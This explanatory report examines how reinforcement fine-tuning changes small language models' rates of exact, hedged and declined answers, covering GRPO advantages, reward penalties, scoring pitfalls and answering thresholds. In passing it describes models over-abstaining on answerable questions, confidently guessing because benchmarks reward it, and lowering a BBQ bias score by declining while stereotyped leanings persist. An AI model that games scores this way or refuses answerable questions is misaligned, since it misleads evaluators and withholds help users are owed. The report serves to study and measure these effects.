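# How reinforcement fine-tuning changes when small language models answer, hedge or decline

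## Exact answers, hedged answers, non-answers and the training that shifts them

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a language model further after it has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The model produces several outputs for a prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-graded outputs more likely. Developers mostly use it to raise accuracy, for instance in mathematics. It also changes how often a model answers outright, answers with reservations, or gives no answer.

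### Three kinds of output

SimpleQA is OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, each with one accepted answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains the grading using a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst.

An exact answer is an output that commits to one specific answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model replies "Wout Weghorst" or "Virgil van Dijk", it has given an exact answer in either case, even though the second is wrong.

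The model might instead give a hedged answer, which is less definite than an exact one. It could express doubt ("probably Weghorst"), give a confidence figure ("60% sure it was Weghorst"), name more than one candidate ("Weghorst or Van Dijk") or leave out detail ("a forward").

A model might also reply "I don't know", tell the user to look up the answer, or return an empty string. Researchers usually call these non-answers abstention. A request for clarification is also a non-answer, although *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should score it as a separate outcome.

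A model's output mix is the proportions of these kinds of response, along with any malformed outputs. This mix depends on more than what the model knows. On SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% of questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 8.6%, so both lacked nearly all the facts tested. Yet Haiku left 75.3% of the questions unattempted, while GPT-4o-mini left only 0.9%. The way their developers trained them is the obvious candidate for explaining this gap.

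The terms "hedging" and "abstention" can mislead because papers use them differently. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the test with 1,000 questions, has a column headed "Hedged" that gives the share of questions a model did not attempt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) defines its "hedging rate" the same way. This report calls both of these rates of non-answers. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, uses "abstention" more broadly, for a spectrum that includes merely expressing uncertainty. Like this report, the grading instructions of *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test for models that read video, count a reply that voices doubt but still commits to an answer as an answer.

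### Why a model might give no answer

The football question has an answer, and a model that fails on it lacks that fact. Other questions leave out information needed to answer them, so more knowledge wouldn't help. Sadi and colleagues created such questions by removing the main referent from 142 factual questions. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Some of the shortened questions still narrowed the answer down considerably.

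Five models answered both the complete questions and the versions missing the referent. All had at least 27 billion parameters, well above the sizes that matter most here. The models answered 98.3% of the complete questions. When the referent was missing, they asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of prompts, and the error rate among their answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Wrong answers included a hedge 27.3% of the time when the question was incomplete and 22.3% when it was complete, a gap that could easily be chance. So a model can decline more often without hedging much more in its answers, which is a good reason to count declining and hedging separately.

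The distinction between an unanswerable question and an unknown fact also matters for training. A model can learn to decline unanswerable questions from their wording, because something in the text is missing or contradictory. But two questions about footballers may look alike even if the model has learned the answer to only one, so training it to decline the other takes some signal about the model itself. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, looked for the limits of a model's knowledge by sampling 256 responses to each training question and marking the question as out of knowledge if none was correct. Unlike the label "unanswerable", which applies to every model, these labels would have to be redone for a different model.

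Refusals of harmful requests are a third category, which this report does not cover. Wen and colleagues group them with the other two under abstention, as a question of human values. But a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well be able to give the correct answer, so a refusal rate from safety research does not show how often a model declines because it lacks an answer.

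### One step of reinforcement fine-tuning

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure draws one. Multiplying these probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole output y in response to a prompt x:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

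The model is therefore a probability distribution over outputs. For the football question, it might put half its probability on exact answers, a fifth on hedged ones and the rest on non-answers, and a user who asked a hundred times would see roughly those proportions. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) treats the prompt as the situation and the complete response as the action, and uses a reward function r(x, y) to assign the response a number.

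The reward can come from a second model trained on human preferences or from a check against a known answer. Either way, it applies to the whole response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token. Reinforcement learning instead rates some of the model's own responses as better and others as worse, so it can make a response less likely as well as more likely.

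In each training step, the policy samples a group of outputs for a question, and the reward function scores each one. The algorithm then computes each output's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than a baseline. The optimiser changes the parameters to make outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

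Most of the experiments on abstention use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its baseline is the group itself:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

TruthRL, by Wei, Yang and colleagues, gives a correct answer a reward of 1, a non-answer 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model produces one correct answer, one non-answer and two wrong answers to the football question, the mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83.

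| Output | Kind | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | exact, correct | 1 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | exact, wrong | −1 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| "Van Dijk, I think" | hedged, wrong | −1 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | non-answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The non-answer received a reward of zero, but the training step still makes it more likely because the group's average reward was below zero. In a group with three correct answers, the same "I don't know" has an advantage of −1.73, so the step makes it less likely. GRPO's effect on a non-answer therefore depends on the model's other attempts at that question.

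The hedged output gets the same reward as the unhedged wrong one. A grader that scores only correctness gives no credit for doubt, and SimpleQA's rules likewise mark an answer that contradicts the reference as incorrect even when the model hedges it. GRPO also gives every token in an output the same advantage when only the final output earns a reward, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. If the third output had been "Weghorst, I think", the words "I think" would have gained probability along with the name.

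If everything except a correct answer instead earns −1, the two wrong answers and the non-answer all get an advantage of −0.58, so the training step penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as the wrong answer "Virgil van Dijk". Non-answers almost disappeared under this reward in the TruthRL experiments. How large the penalty for errors should be, and when it makes declining worthwhile, has to be calculated separately.

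The model learns nothing from a step in which all four outputs earn the same reward, because each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that this holds however many of the outputs were wrong. It happens often. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics in groups of four, and in 69% of the groups all the rewards were the same.

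The experiments include two relatives of GRPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and mean-baseline methods. PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), typically takes its baseline from a learned value function that predicts the reward. Like GRPO, it clips the objective to remove the incentive for large changes in probability within one update. Mean-baseline methods subtract an average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes one of them, RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs in its group.

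### The KL penalty

The advantage does not keep the model close to its starting point, so many training runs add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and compares the probabilities that the two models give to the sampled outputs. The further the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, the more is subtracted from the reward. A coefficient β scales the penalty, and β = 0 switches it off. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy trained only to maximize a learned reward may exploit that reward's mistakes.

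If training moves a model from declining a question 10% of the time to declining it 90% of the time, that shift adds about 1.76 to the divergence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts typical values of β, the weight on the divergence penalty, between 0.001 and 0.05. At 0.04, the shift adds 0.07 to the penalty. If the model's answers to the question are all wrong, and wrong answers score −1 and non-answers 0, the same shift raises the average reward by 0.8. Even a very large change in the output mix can therefore improve the training objective by a wide margin under a penalty of ordinary size.

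### What counts as small

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. "Small" here means up to about 8 billion parameters, and models under 4 billion get the most attention. The boundary is a convention. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, such as those in the TruthRL experiments, are near the limit, and the five that Sadi and colleagues questioned are far larger. A small model stores fewer facts, so it knows the answers to fewer questions on any factual test, and its proportions of exact answers, hedged answers and non-answers may not hold for a large model.

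Small models appeal to researchers mostly because they take little computing time to train. *Abstain-R1* (2026) applied GRPO to a 3-billion-parameter model, and 100 training steps took about five hours on four A100 chips (Nvidia data-centre processors), or roughly 20 chip-hours in total. Researchers can easily repeat a run this short with a different reward or random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. Repeat runs are scarcer for larger models, and Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter result rests on a single seed.

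Runs that need little compute also let a researcher save the model at many points, called checkpoints, and put the same questions to each. Answering behaviour can change quickly. In Che and colleagues' experiments, models stopped answering some questions within ten optimiser steps, even though they could still solve them. Someone who looked only at the first and last checkpoints would see that the models had stopped answering, but not whether this happened gradually or almost at once.

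Small models also make it practical to compare many training recipes. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) compared recipes on models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, adding the option "Cannot be determined" to multiple-choice questions on which it is never correct. The 135-million-parameter model chose it on 36.5% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test, and on 30.7% of those in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate fell to 24.1% on ARC-Challenge but rose to 69.0% on CommonsenseQA. These numbers come from one seed, and the training was not reinforcement fine-tuning. Still, either test alone would have given a misleading picture of how the training changed the model's readiness to answer.

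## How outputs are sorted and counted during training

A sorting rule assigns each reply from a checkpoint to a class. The share of replies in each class becomes one point on a curve, which may show, for example, that a model declines more questions as training goes on. Choices about how to sort and count the replies can move that point by tens of percentage points, even when the model is the same.

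### Sorting the text

The simplest rule searches the output for a fixed phrase such as "I don't know". It takes almost no computation and always classifies the same text the same way. But it misses "I can't work this out", and it counts "I don't know for certain, but probably Weghorst" as a non-answer although the reply names a player. Outputs from models that reason in writing before they answer are even harder to sort this way. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) quotes a reply in which DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, drafts "I don't know" as the safest response to a salary problem and then ends with a wrong number. A phrase search over the whole text would count that reply as declining.

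A required answer field avoids this. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another, and the sorter read only the final answer. However, this means the sorter ignores any doubt expressed outside the field. One output contains the words "I think I'm stuck here" and then a complete, wrong solution, and the sorter counts it only as a wrong answer.

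Strict matching inside the field also marks some correct answers as wrong. On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues recorded some outputs as wrong that differed from the reference only in notation, such as the typesetting command for a fraction. These were about 1% of all outputs. They made up 10.2% of the recorded wrong answers when training had no penalty for errors and 18.9% when a wrong answer lost one point. The share was higher with the penalty because there were fewer real errors.

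Some researchers ask the model how confident it is and count low-confidence answers as non-answers. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), An and Xu ask for an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure" and count every "unsure" as abstention. "Van Dijk" marked "unsure" is therefore a non-answer in their results but a hedged answer in this report. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and counted every answer rated 3 or lower as a non-answer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on multiple-choice questions about Carnatic music, the classical music of South India, with a prompt that encouraged abstention. Its non-answer rate was 6.1% when it only picked an option and 42.8% when it also gave a rating. The conversion may not explain the whole gap, because asking for a rating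 may also have changed some of the model's picks.

With multiple-choice questions, a researcher can skip the written reply and select the option whose letter the model gives the highest probability as its first token. *MASCRDM* (2026) uses a variant that compares the average log-probability per token of each full option. Both methods always return an option, so no output is malformed, but it may not be the option the model would have written after some reasoning. Neither method records hedging, so a model that gives Weghorst 34% and two rivals 33% each gets the same entry as one that gives him 99%.

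A language-model judge compares each output with the question and reference answer and grades it according to written instructions. It can recognise "no idea, sorry" as declining and match an answer phrased in an unexpected way. Its treatment of hedged text depends on the instructions. SimpleQA's rules count a hedged answer as correct or incorrect, while a judge using the broader definition in Wen and colleagues' survey could count it as an abstention. Some graders give credit to hedged text that commits to very little, which is a problem for training when the judge also supplies the reward. To plot hedged answers separately, a researcher has to give the judge a separate class for them and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

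### Malformed and truncated outputs

An output that lacks the answer field, or hits the length limit before the answer, is neither an answer nor a decision to decline. Such outputs can be very common early in training. Qwen3-1.7B initially hit the 4,096-token limit on 90% of the hard logic puzzles and 25% of the easy ones. The early model looks reckless or cautious depending on whether the sorter counts these outputs as wrong answers or as non-answers.

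Mohamadi and colleagues also gave this model a short warm-up on medical multiple-choice questions, rewarding correct answers and penalizing bad formatting. Accuracy rose from 32.9% to 48.0%, while the share of well-formed outputs rose from 57.7% to 97.7%, almost entirely because truncation disappeared. Dividing accuracy by that share gives the accuracy among well-formed outputs, which fell from 57.0% to 49.1%. The questions the model could finish at the start were probably the easier ones. The 15-point rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model got better at medicine.

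*One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks* (Deng, Arif and colleagues, 2026) reports an even starker case on BBQ, a test of social bias with three options per question. Before training, Mistral 7B scored 0.0% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.4%, where random guessing would give about 33%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the grader could not extract an answer from most outputs. After GRPO on a single example, the two models scored 97.8% and 96.0%, and some of that gain must come from formatting.

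Many papers count malformed outputs as wrong answers in their headline figures. This is defensible, since malformed outputs are useless to a user, but papers should also report them separately. Mohamadi and colleagues do, and in their mathematics runs better formatting accounts for about a quarter of the drop in recorded errors between no penalty and a one-point penalty.

### From counts to rates

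Suppose a researcher puts 1,000 questions to a model, of which 200 are unanswerable, and sorts one output per question. These numbers are invented:

| Class | Answerable | Unanswerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, correct | 300 | – | 300 |
| Exact, wrong | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| Hedged, correct | 60 | – | 60 |
| Hedged, wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-answer | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Malformed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
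| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. Five measures recur in the literature under various names, and the next table gives each of them under three sorting rules. In the "Standard" column, hedged answers count as answers and malformed outputs are a separate class. The other two columns each change one of those choices.

| Measure | Calculation | Standard | Hedged filed as non-answers | Malformed filed as wrong |
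|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answers ÷ all outputs | 75.0% | 59.0% | 80.0% |
| Conditional accuracy | correct ÷ answers | 48.0% | 50.8% | 45.0% |
| Refusal rate on unanswerable questions | non-answers ÷ unanswerable questions | 40.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Over-abstention | non-answers to answerable questions ÷ answerable questions | 15.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| Truthfulness score | (correct − wrong) ÷ all outputs | −3.0% | +1.0% | −8.0% |

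Counting the 160 hedged answers as non-answers more than doubles over-abstention and turns the truthfulness score from negative to positive, even though the outputs are the same. Two papers can therefore report truthfulness scores with opposite signs for models that behave alike.

Over-abstention is hard to interpret because the 120 answerable questions that the model declined include some it would have got wrong, and declining those was sensible. An and Xu address this by running the starting model first. Questions it answers correctly are "known" and the rest are "unknown", and declining counts against the trained model only when the question is known. But their scheme has no category for questions that the starting model missed and the trained model gets right. When they trained Llama 3 8B, its accuracy on one test rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, so at least a tenth of the questions belonged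 in that missing category.

The truthfulness score comes from a more general formula in which Wei and colleagues weight correct answers, non-answers and wrong answers separately. By default, the weights equal the training rewards, so a model that declines every question scores zero. On hard tests, that can be higher than the score of a model that tries to answer. For example, every version of Qwen2.5-7B they tested without retrieved documents scored below zero on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. The score should therefore be reported alongside coverage.

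### What moves a curve when the model's rule does not change

The prompt is the most powerful of these influences. Madhusudhan and colleagues always offered "I Don't Know/None of the above" as an option, and in one condition they added a clause that warned of the consequences of wrong answers and encouraged abstention. On the Carnatic music questions, the clause alone raised Mistral 7B's non-answer rate from 2.4% to 31% and its refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 3.5% to 35.5%. Since half the questions were unanswerable, the refusal rate on answerable questions must have risen from about 1% to about 27%. The clause made the model decline far more questions of both kinds, and it declined unanswerable questions only modestly more often than answerable ones. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle prompt also instructs the model to output "I don't know" whenever it is not confident, so their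 curves show the effect of training with that instruction in place.

Decoding, the way a model picks its next token, also affects the counts. Training samples tokens, but evaluation often uses greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest one. Suppose a model begins "I don't know" with probability 45% on every question and otherwise gives one particular answer. Its non-answer rate is 45% with sampling and 0% with greedy decoding. If training raises the probability to 55%, the sampled rate rises by ten points and the greedy rate goes from 0% to 100%. The effect is smaller in real models because their probabilities vary from question to question. The most cautious mathematics model of Mohamadi and colleagues got 64.0% right with greedy decoding and 62.9% when they averaged 16 samples per question.

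Taking a vote among several sampled answers, another form of decoding, also changes how often a model declines. Wei and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, before any fine-tuning, declined more often as the vote included more samples.

The overall decline rate depends on the mix of questions. The invented model above declines 40% of unanswerable questions and 15% of answerable ones, so it declines 20% overall when a fifth of the test is unanswerable and 27.5% when half is. A curve drawn from training batches can fluctuate for this reason alone, because each batch contains a different share of unanswerable questions. Plotting results on a fixed validation set, split by type of question, removes this source of variation.

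Finally, researchers have to choose which checkpoint to report. Mohamadi and colleagues saved their mathematics models every ten steps and picked the one with the highest validation reward, which was step 110 for some penalties and step 140 or 150 for others. They reported results on the same validation questions, and acknowledge that a separate test set would be cleaner, because part of the selected checkpoint's score is due to luck. The choice of checkpoint can also change the main result. One of their puzzle models declined 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 and about 10% by step 300.

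### Sampling error and variation between runs

A rate measured on 1,000 questions is an estimate of the rate on all questions of that kind. For a measured rate p from n independent questions, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 non-answers in 1,000 outputs, p is 0.20 and the interval runs from 17.5% to 22.5%. Rates for subgroups are less certain. The 40% refusal rate on unanswerable questions is based on only 200 questions, so its interval runs from 33% to 47%. Repeated attempts at the same question tend to resemble each other, so they narrow the interval less than the formula implies. A training step in the experiments of Mohamadi and colleagues produces 2,048 outputs from eight attempts at each of 256 questions, so using n = 2,048 in the formula would give an interval that is too narrow.

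The interval applies to one fixed set of parameters, so it accounts for variation in which questions were drawn but not for variation between training runs. Training again with a new random seed would produce a second model with different parameters and possibly a different true rate. Testing the first model on 100,000 questions would narrow its interval to a quarter of a percentage point either side, but it wouldn't measure the second model's rate.

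Measuring how much results vary between training runs requires repeating the runs, and a few repeats give only a rough estimate. Suppose three seeds end with non-answer rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. The 95% interval for the average over seeds runs from about 8% to 32%, using the multiplier for three observations (4.30 instead of 1.96). Mohamadi and colleagues suspect that randomness in training explains why some of their models did worse at the penalty they were trained for than a model trained for a neighbouring penalty, but they can't confirm this without repeated runs.

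The number of seeds also changes the shape of an averaged curve. If each run switches abruptly from answering to declining, but at a different step, the share of questions declined, averaged over many runs, rises smoothly. To tell whether the change was sudden, a researcher has to look at each run separately.

### How a summary score can mislead

BBQ, the bias test mentioned above, shows what can happen when one number combines the non-answer rate with something else. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote short scenes about two people from different groups, such as a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club, followed by a question like "Who was forgetful?" In the ambiguous version nothing in the scene settles the matter, and the correct option is always some form of "unknown". Accuracy on ambiguous items is therefore the same thing as the abstention rate, and their bias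 score becomes

bias score = (1 − abstention rate) × bias among committed answers

The second factor is twice the share of committed answers that follow the stereotype, minus one. It is 0 when answers split evenly and 1 when all of them follow the stereotype.

If a model declines 400 of 1,000 ambiguous questions and follows the stereotype in 390 of its 600 answers, its bias among those answers is 0.30 and its score is 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. If it declines 700 questions after training and follows the stereotype in 225 of the remaining 300, its bias among answers rises to 0.50, but its score falls to 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15. Parrish and colleagues scaled the score this way because biased answers do more harm the more often they occur, and this model does produce fewer of them after training. But the lower score doesn't show fairer judgement, because a larger share of the model's answers now follow the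 stereotype.

Measurements on small models show that this is a practical concern. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) ran BBQ on models compressed by storing their numbers at lower precision. Compression differs from reinforcement fine-tuning but raises the same scoring problem. In one compressed version of SmolLM2-1.7B, biased responses fell by 15.1 percentage points, while non-answers to questions with a stated answer rose by 16.0 points. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 43.3% to 42.9%. Of the 26 compressed models that gave fewer biased responses, 20 also declined more of the questions they should have answered. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Across five versions, over-abstention changed in a consistent direction for only 13 of the 50 compressed models.

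Paxton and colleagues then removed the "unknown" option from questions that the models had declined. The models chose a mix of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers, in proportions that varied by social category. The non-answers had hidden those leanings without removing them. GRPO can produce non-answers of this kind with very little training data. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on one BBQ example, its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 92.9%, and placing the example in the untrained model's prompt raised it to 99.0%. They attribute the gain to a single cue, to answer "not enough information" when the scene singles out nobody. A model can learn that cue and still name the same person as before when it has to choose.

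## What each reward makes it best to do

Whether a model gains by declining a question depends on the reward and on how likely its answer is to be correct. Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, and the model has an accurate value of p when it chooses its output. The best policy is then to choose the option with the highest average reward.

### One point for a correct answer, nothing otherwise

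Many training runs give a correct answer a reward of 1 and everything else 0. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p on average and declining earns 0, so answering is never worse, and it is better whenever p is above zero. Even a model with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average by answering.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They assume that the list of plausible responses is finite and that at least one actual answer on it is correct. The answers' probabilities of being correct must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero, and giving it earns more on average than "I don't know". This holds whatever the model's beliefs are. A model with no information about someone's birthday that names any date will be right about once in 365 attempts.

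The proof holds only if a correct answer is on the list. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes multiple-choice tests from tests where the model writes its own answer. In multiple-choice tests, a blind guess always has some chance of being right. When the model writes its own answer, guessing beats declining only if the model has some information to go on. If a question is unanswerable and the grader accepts no answer to it, p is zero. Inventing an answer and declining then both earn nothing, so the reward favors neither. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, by contrast, declining earns the full point.

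Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which option is best. One TruthRL reward gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. This is the 1-or-0 reward doubled and then lowered by one, so it favours guessing in the same way.

### The case for penalizing errors

Kalai and colleagues use this result to explain why language models still state falsehoods confidently after developers have tried to train them not to. Developers compare models on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give no credit for declining, including nine of the ten popular ones the researchers examined. The exception was WildBench, where a language-model judge rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. The judge is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so a partly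 invented answer may still outscore "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini declines more often and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy.

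A benchmark affects a model only through developers' choices, unless its scoring is also used as the reward in reinforcement fine-tuning, which changes the model directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* makes this point about GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which any response without the number in the answer key scores zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting marks for wrong answers, as some school exams do. They add that the question should state the penalty, because the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can carry. A single model can in principle do best at every penalty if the question states it. Otherwise, a model with the right amount of caution for one penalty will be too cautious or too bold for another.

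The *Nature* version reports a test of this on four frontier models, all much larger than the small models this report focuses on. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. With questions that didn't state the scoring, this check reduced both errors and accuracy, so a ranking by accuracy would favor leaving it out. When the questions stated the scoring, the models did better with a check of this kind at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, they picked the better of the two answers instead of declining.

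But stating a penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Mohamadi and colleagues found an even weaker effect in 11 frontier models, which typically declined less than 1% of mathematics, medical and science questions, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. They therefore put the penalty into the training reward instead of the prompt.

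### The answering threshold

Let a correct answer earn 1, a non-answer 0 and a wrong answer −λ. The average reward for answering is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

which is above zero when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

This is the answering threshold, which means the model should answer when it is more than λ times as likely to be right as wrong. The table also gives the average reward for answering at two values of p.

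| Error penalty λ | Answering threshold | Answering at p = 0.6 | Answering at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | −1.20 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −3.40 | −0.10 |

At a penalty of 10, even an answer with a 90% chance of being right loses points on average. The TruthRL experiments used a penalty of 1, Che and colleagues ran simulations at 4.5, and Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with penalties from 0 to 20.

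C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it, and researchers still call it Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the usual form, in which rejecting an input incurs a loss of c and an error incurs a loss of 1. The system should classify when the probability of its most likely class exceeds 1 − c. A rejection loss of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8, the same threshold as an error penalty of 4.

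A reward can also pay for declining instead of charging for errors. If a correct answer earns 1, a non-answer 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, answering pays above p = 0.75, exactly as it does with an error penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

Training rewards usually need a penalty for malformed outputs too. Mohamadi and colleagues set it at half the error penalty. A model can always avoid this penalty by declining, so the best policy produces no malformed outputs when λ is above zero. At λ = 0, malformed outputs carry no penalty, and they adjusted that run's settings to control the format.

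### Adding a hedged answer

Now suppose the grader gives hedged answers their own rewards. "Weghorst, I think" earns h if it is right and −μ if it is wrong, where h is less than 1 and μ is less than λ. Its average reward is

hp − μ(1 − p) = (h + μ)p − μ

so hedging beats declining when

p > μ / (h + μ)

Compared with an exact answer, the hedge gives up 1 − h when the answer is right and saves λ − μ when it is wrong. The exact answer is better when (1 + λ)p − λ exceeds (h + μ)p − μ, which rearranges to

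p > (λ − μ) / (1 − h + λ − μ)

Hedging is the best option only between these two thresholds. There is a gap between them only if the threshold for hedging is the lower one, and multiplying out the fractions reduces that condition to

μ < hλ

In other words, a hedge has to keep a larger share of the reward for being right than of the penalty for being wrong. With λ = 2 and h = μ = 0.4, it keeps 40% of the reward and 20% of the penalty, so the condition holds. The model should then decline when p is below 0.4/0.8 = 0.50, hedge when p is between 0.50 and about 0.73 (1.6/2.2), and give an exact answer when p is higher.

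| p | Exact answer | Hedged answer | Non-answer | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.10 | −0.16 | 0 | Decline |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0 | Hedge |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 | Hedge |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0 | Exact answer |

Without the hedged option, the threshold for giving an exact answer would be 0.67. Most of the hedging range therefore covers questions the model would otherwise do best to decline. A narrow part at the top covers questions where an exact answer would already have earned some reward.

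If the error penalty is 1, there is no range of p in which the same hedge is the best choice. It keeps 40% of both the gain and the loss, so its average reward is always 0.4 times that of an exact answer. The model does best to decline below p = 0.5 and to give the exact answer above it. If the grader ignores hedging, then h = 1 and μ = λ, so the hedged and exact versions of an answer earn the same reward.

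If a wrong hedged answer carries no penalty (μ = 0), hedging earns hp on average, which is more than zero whenever p is. Declining is then never the best option for a question the model has any chance of getting right. With λ = 2 and h = 0.4, the model should hedge up to p = 0.77. Even at h = 0.01, where the threshold for exact answers is 0.67, almost the same as with no hedged option, the model should hedge below the threshold instead of declining. A judge that gives a little credit for "possibly Weghorst" and never penalizes it would have this effect.

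These thresholds apply to hedges that are right as often as the plain answer, such as the same name followed by "I think". A hedge that leaves out detail can be right far more often. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date. If a model can identify only the season of someone's birthday, an exact date has about a 1 in 91 chance of being right and an average reward of −1.97 when λ is 2. The vaguer reply is certain to be right, so it gets the full 0.4 if the grader accepts it as a correct hedge. Rewards that score a stated confidence figure need a separate calculation.

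### From thresholds to an output mix

The thresholds determine the best action at each value of p, but how often the model takes each action also depends on how its questions are spread over p. If a test's questions are spread evenly over all values of p, the best policy in the example declines 50% of them, hedges on 23% and answers 27% exactly. A small model might have p = 0.1 on eight questions in ten, 0.6 on one and 0.9 on one. The same policy then declines 80%, hedges on 10% and answers 10% exactly. A model that stores fewer facts should therefore decline more often under the same reward, even if its thresholds are no stricter.

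Any model that comes close to maximizing such a reward will decline hard questions, hedge on middling ones and give exact answers to easy ones. Finding this pattern after training is therefore a sign that the optimisation worked. It doesn't show how the model tells the questions apart, because any cue that rises and falls with p could produce a similar pattern.

### What the derivation assumes

The calculation assumes that p is known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the relevant probabilities, which is rarely available in real problems. However, the exact value of p isn't needed. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that a system with a threshold of 0.8 only needs to determine whether p is above 0.8, so values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.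 With a hedged option, the model needs to determine which of three zones p falls in.

A small error in the model's estimate of p loses little reward when p is near the threshold, but a large error can lose much more. Suppose the model estimates p at 0.9 when the true value is 0.7. With an error penalty of 1, it answers and gains 0.40 on average. With a penalty of 4.5, it still answers but loses 0.65 on average. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes using a separate threshold for each class instead.

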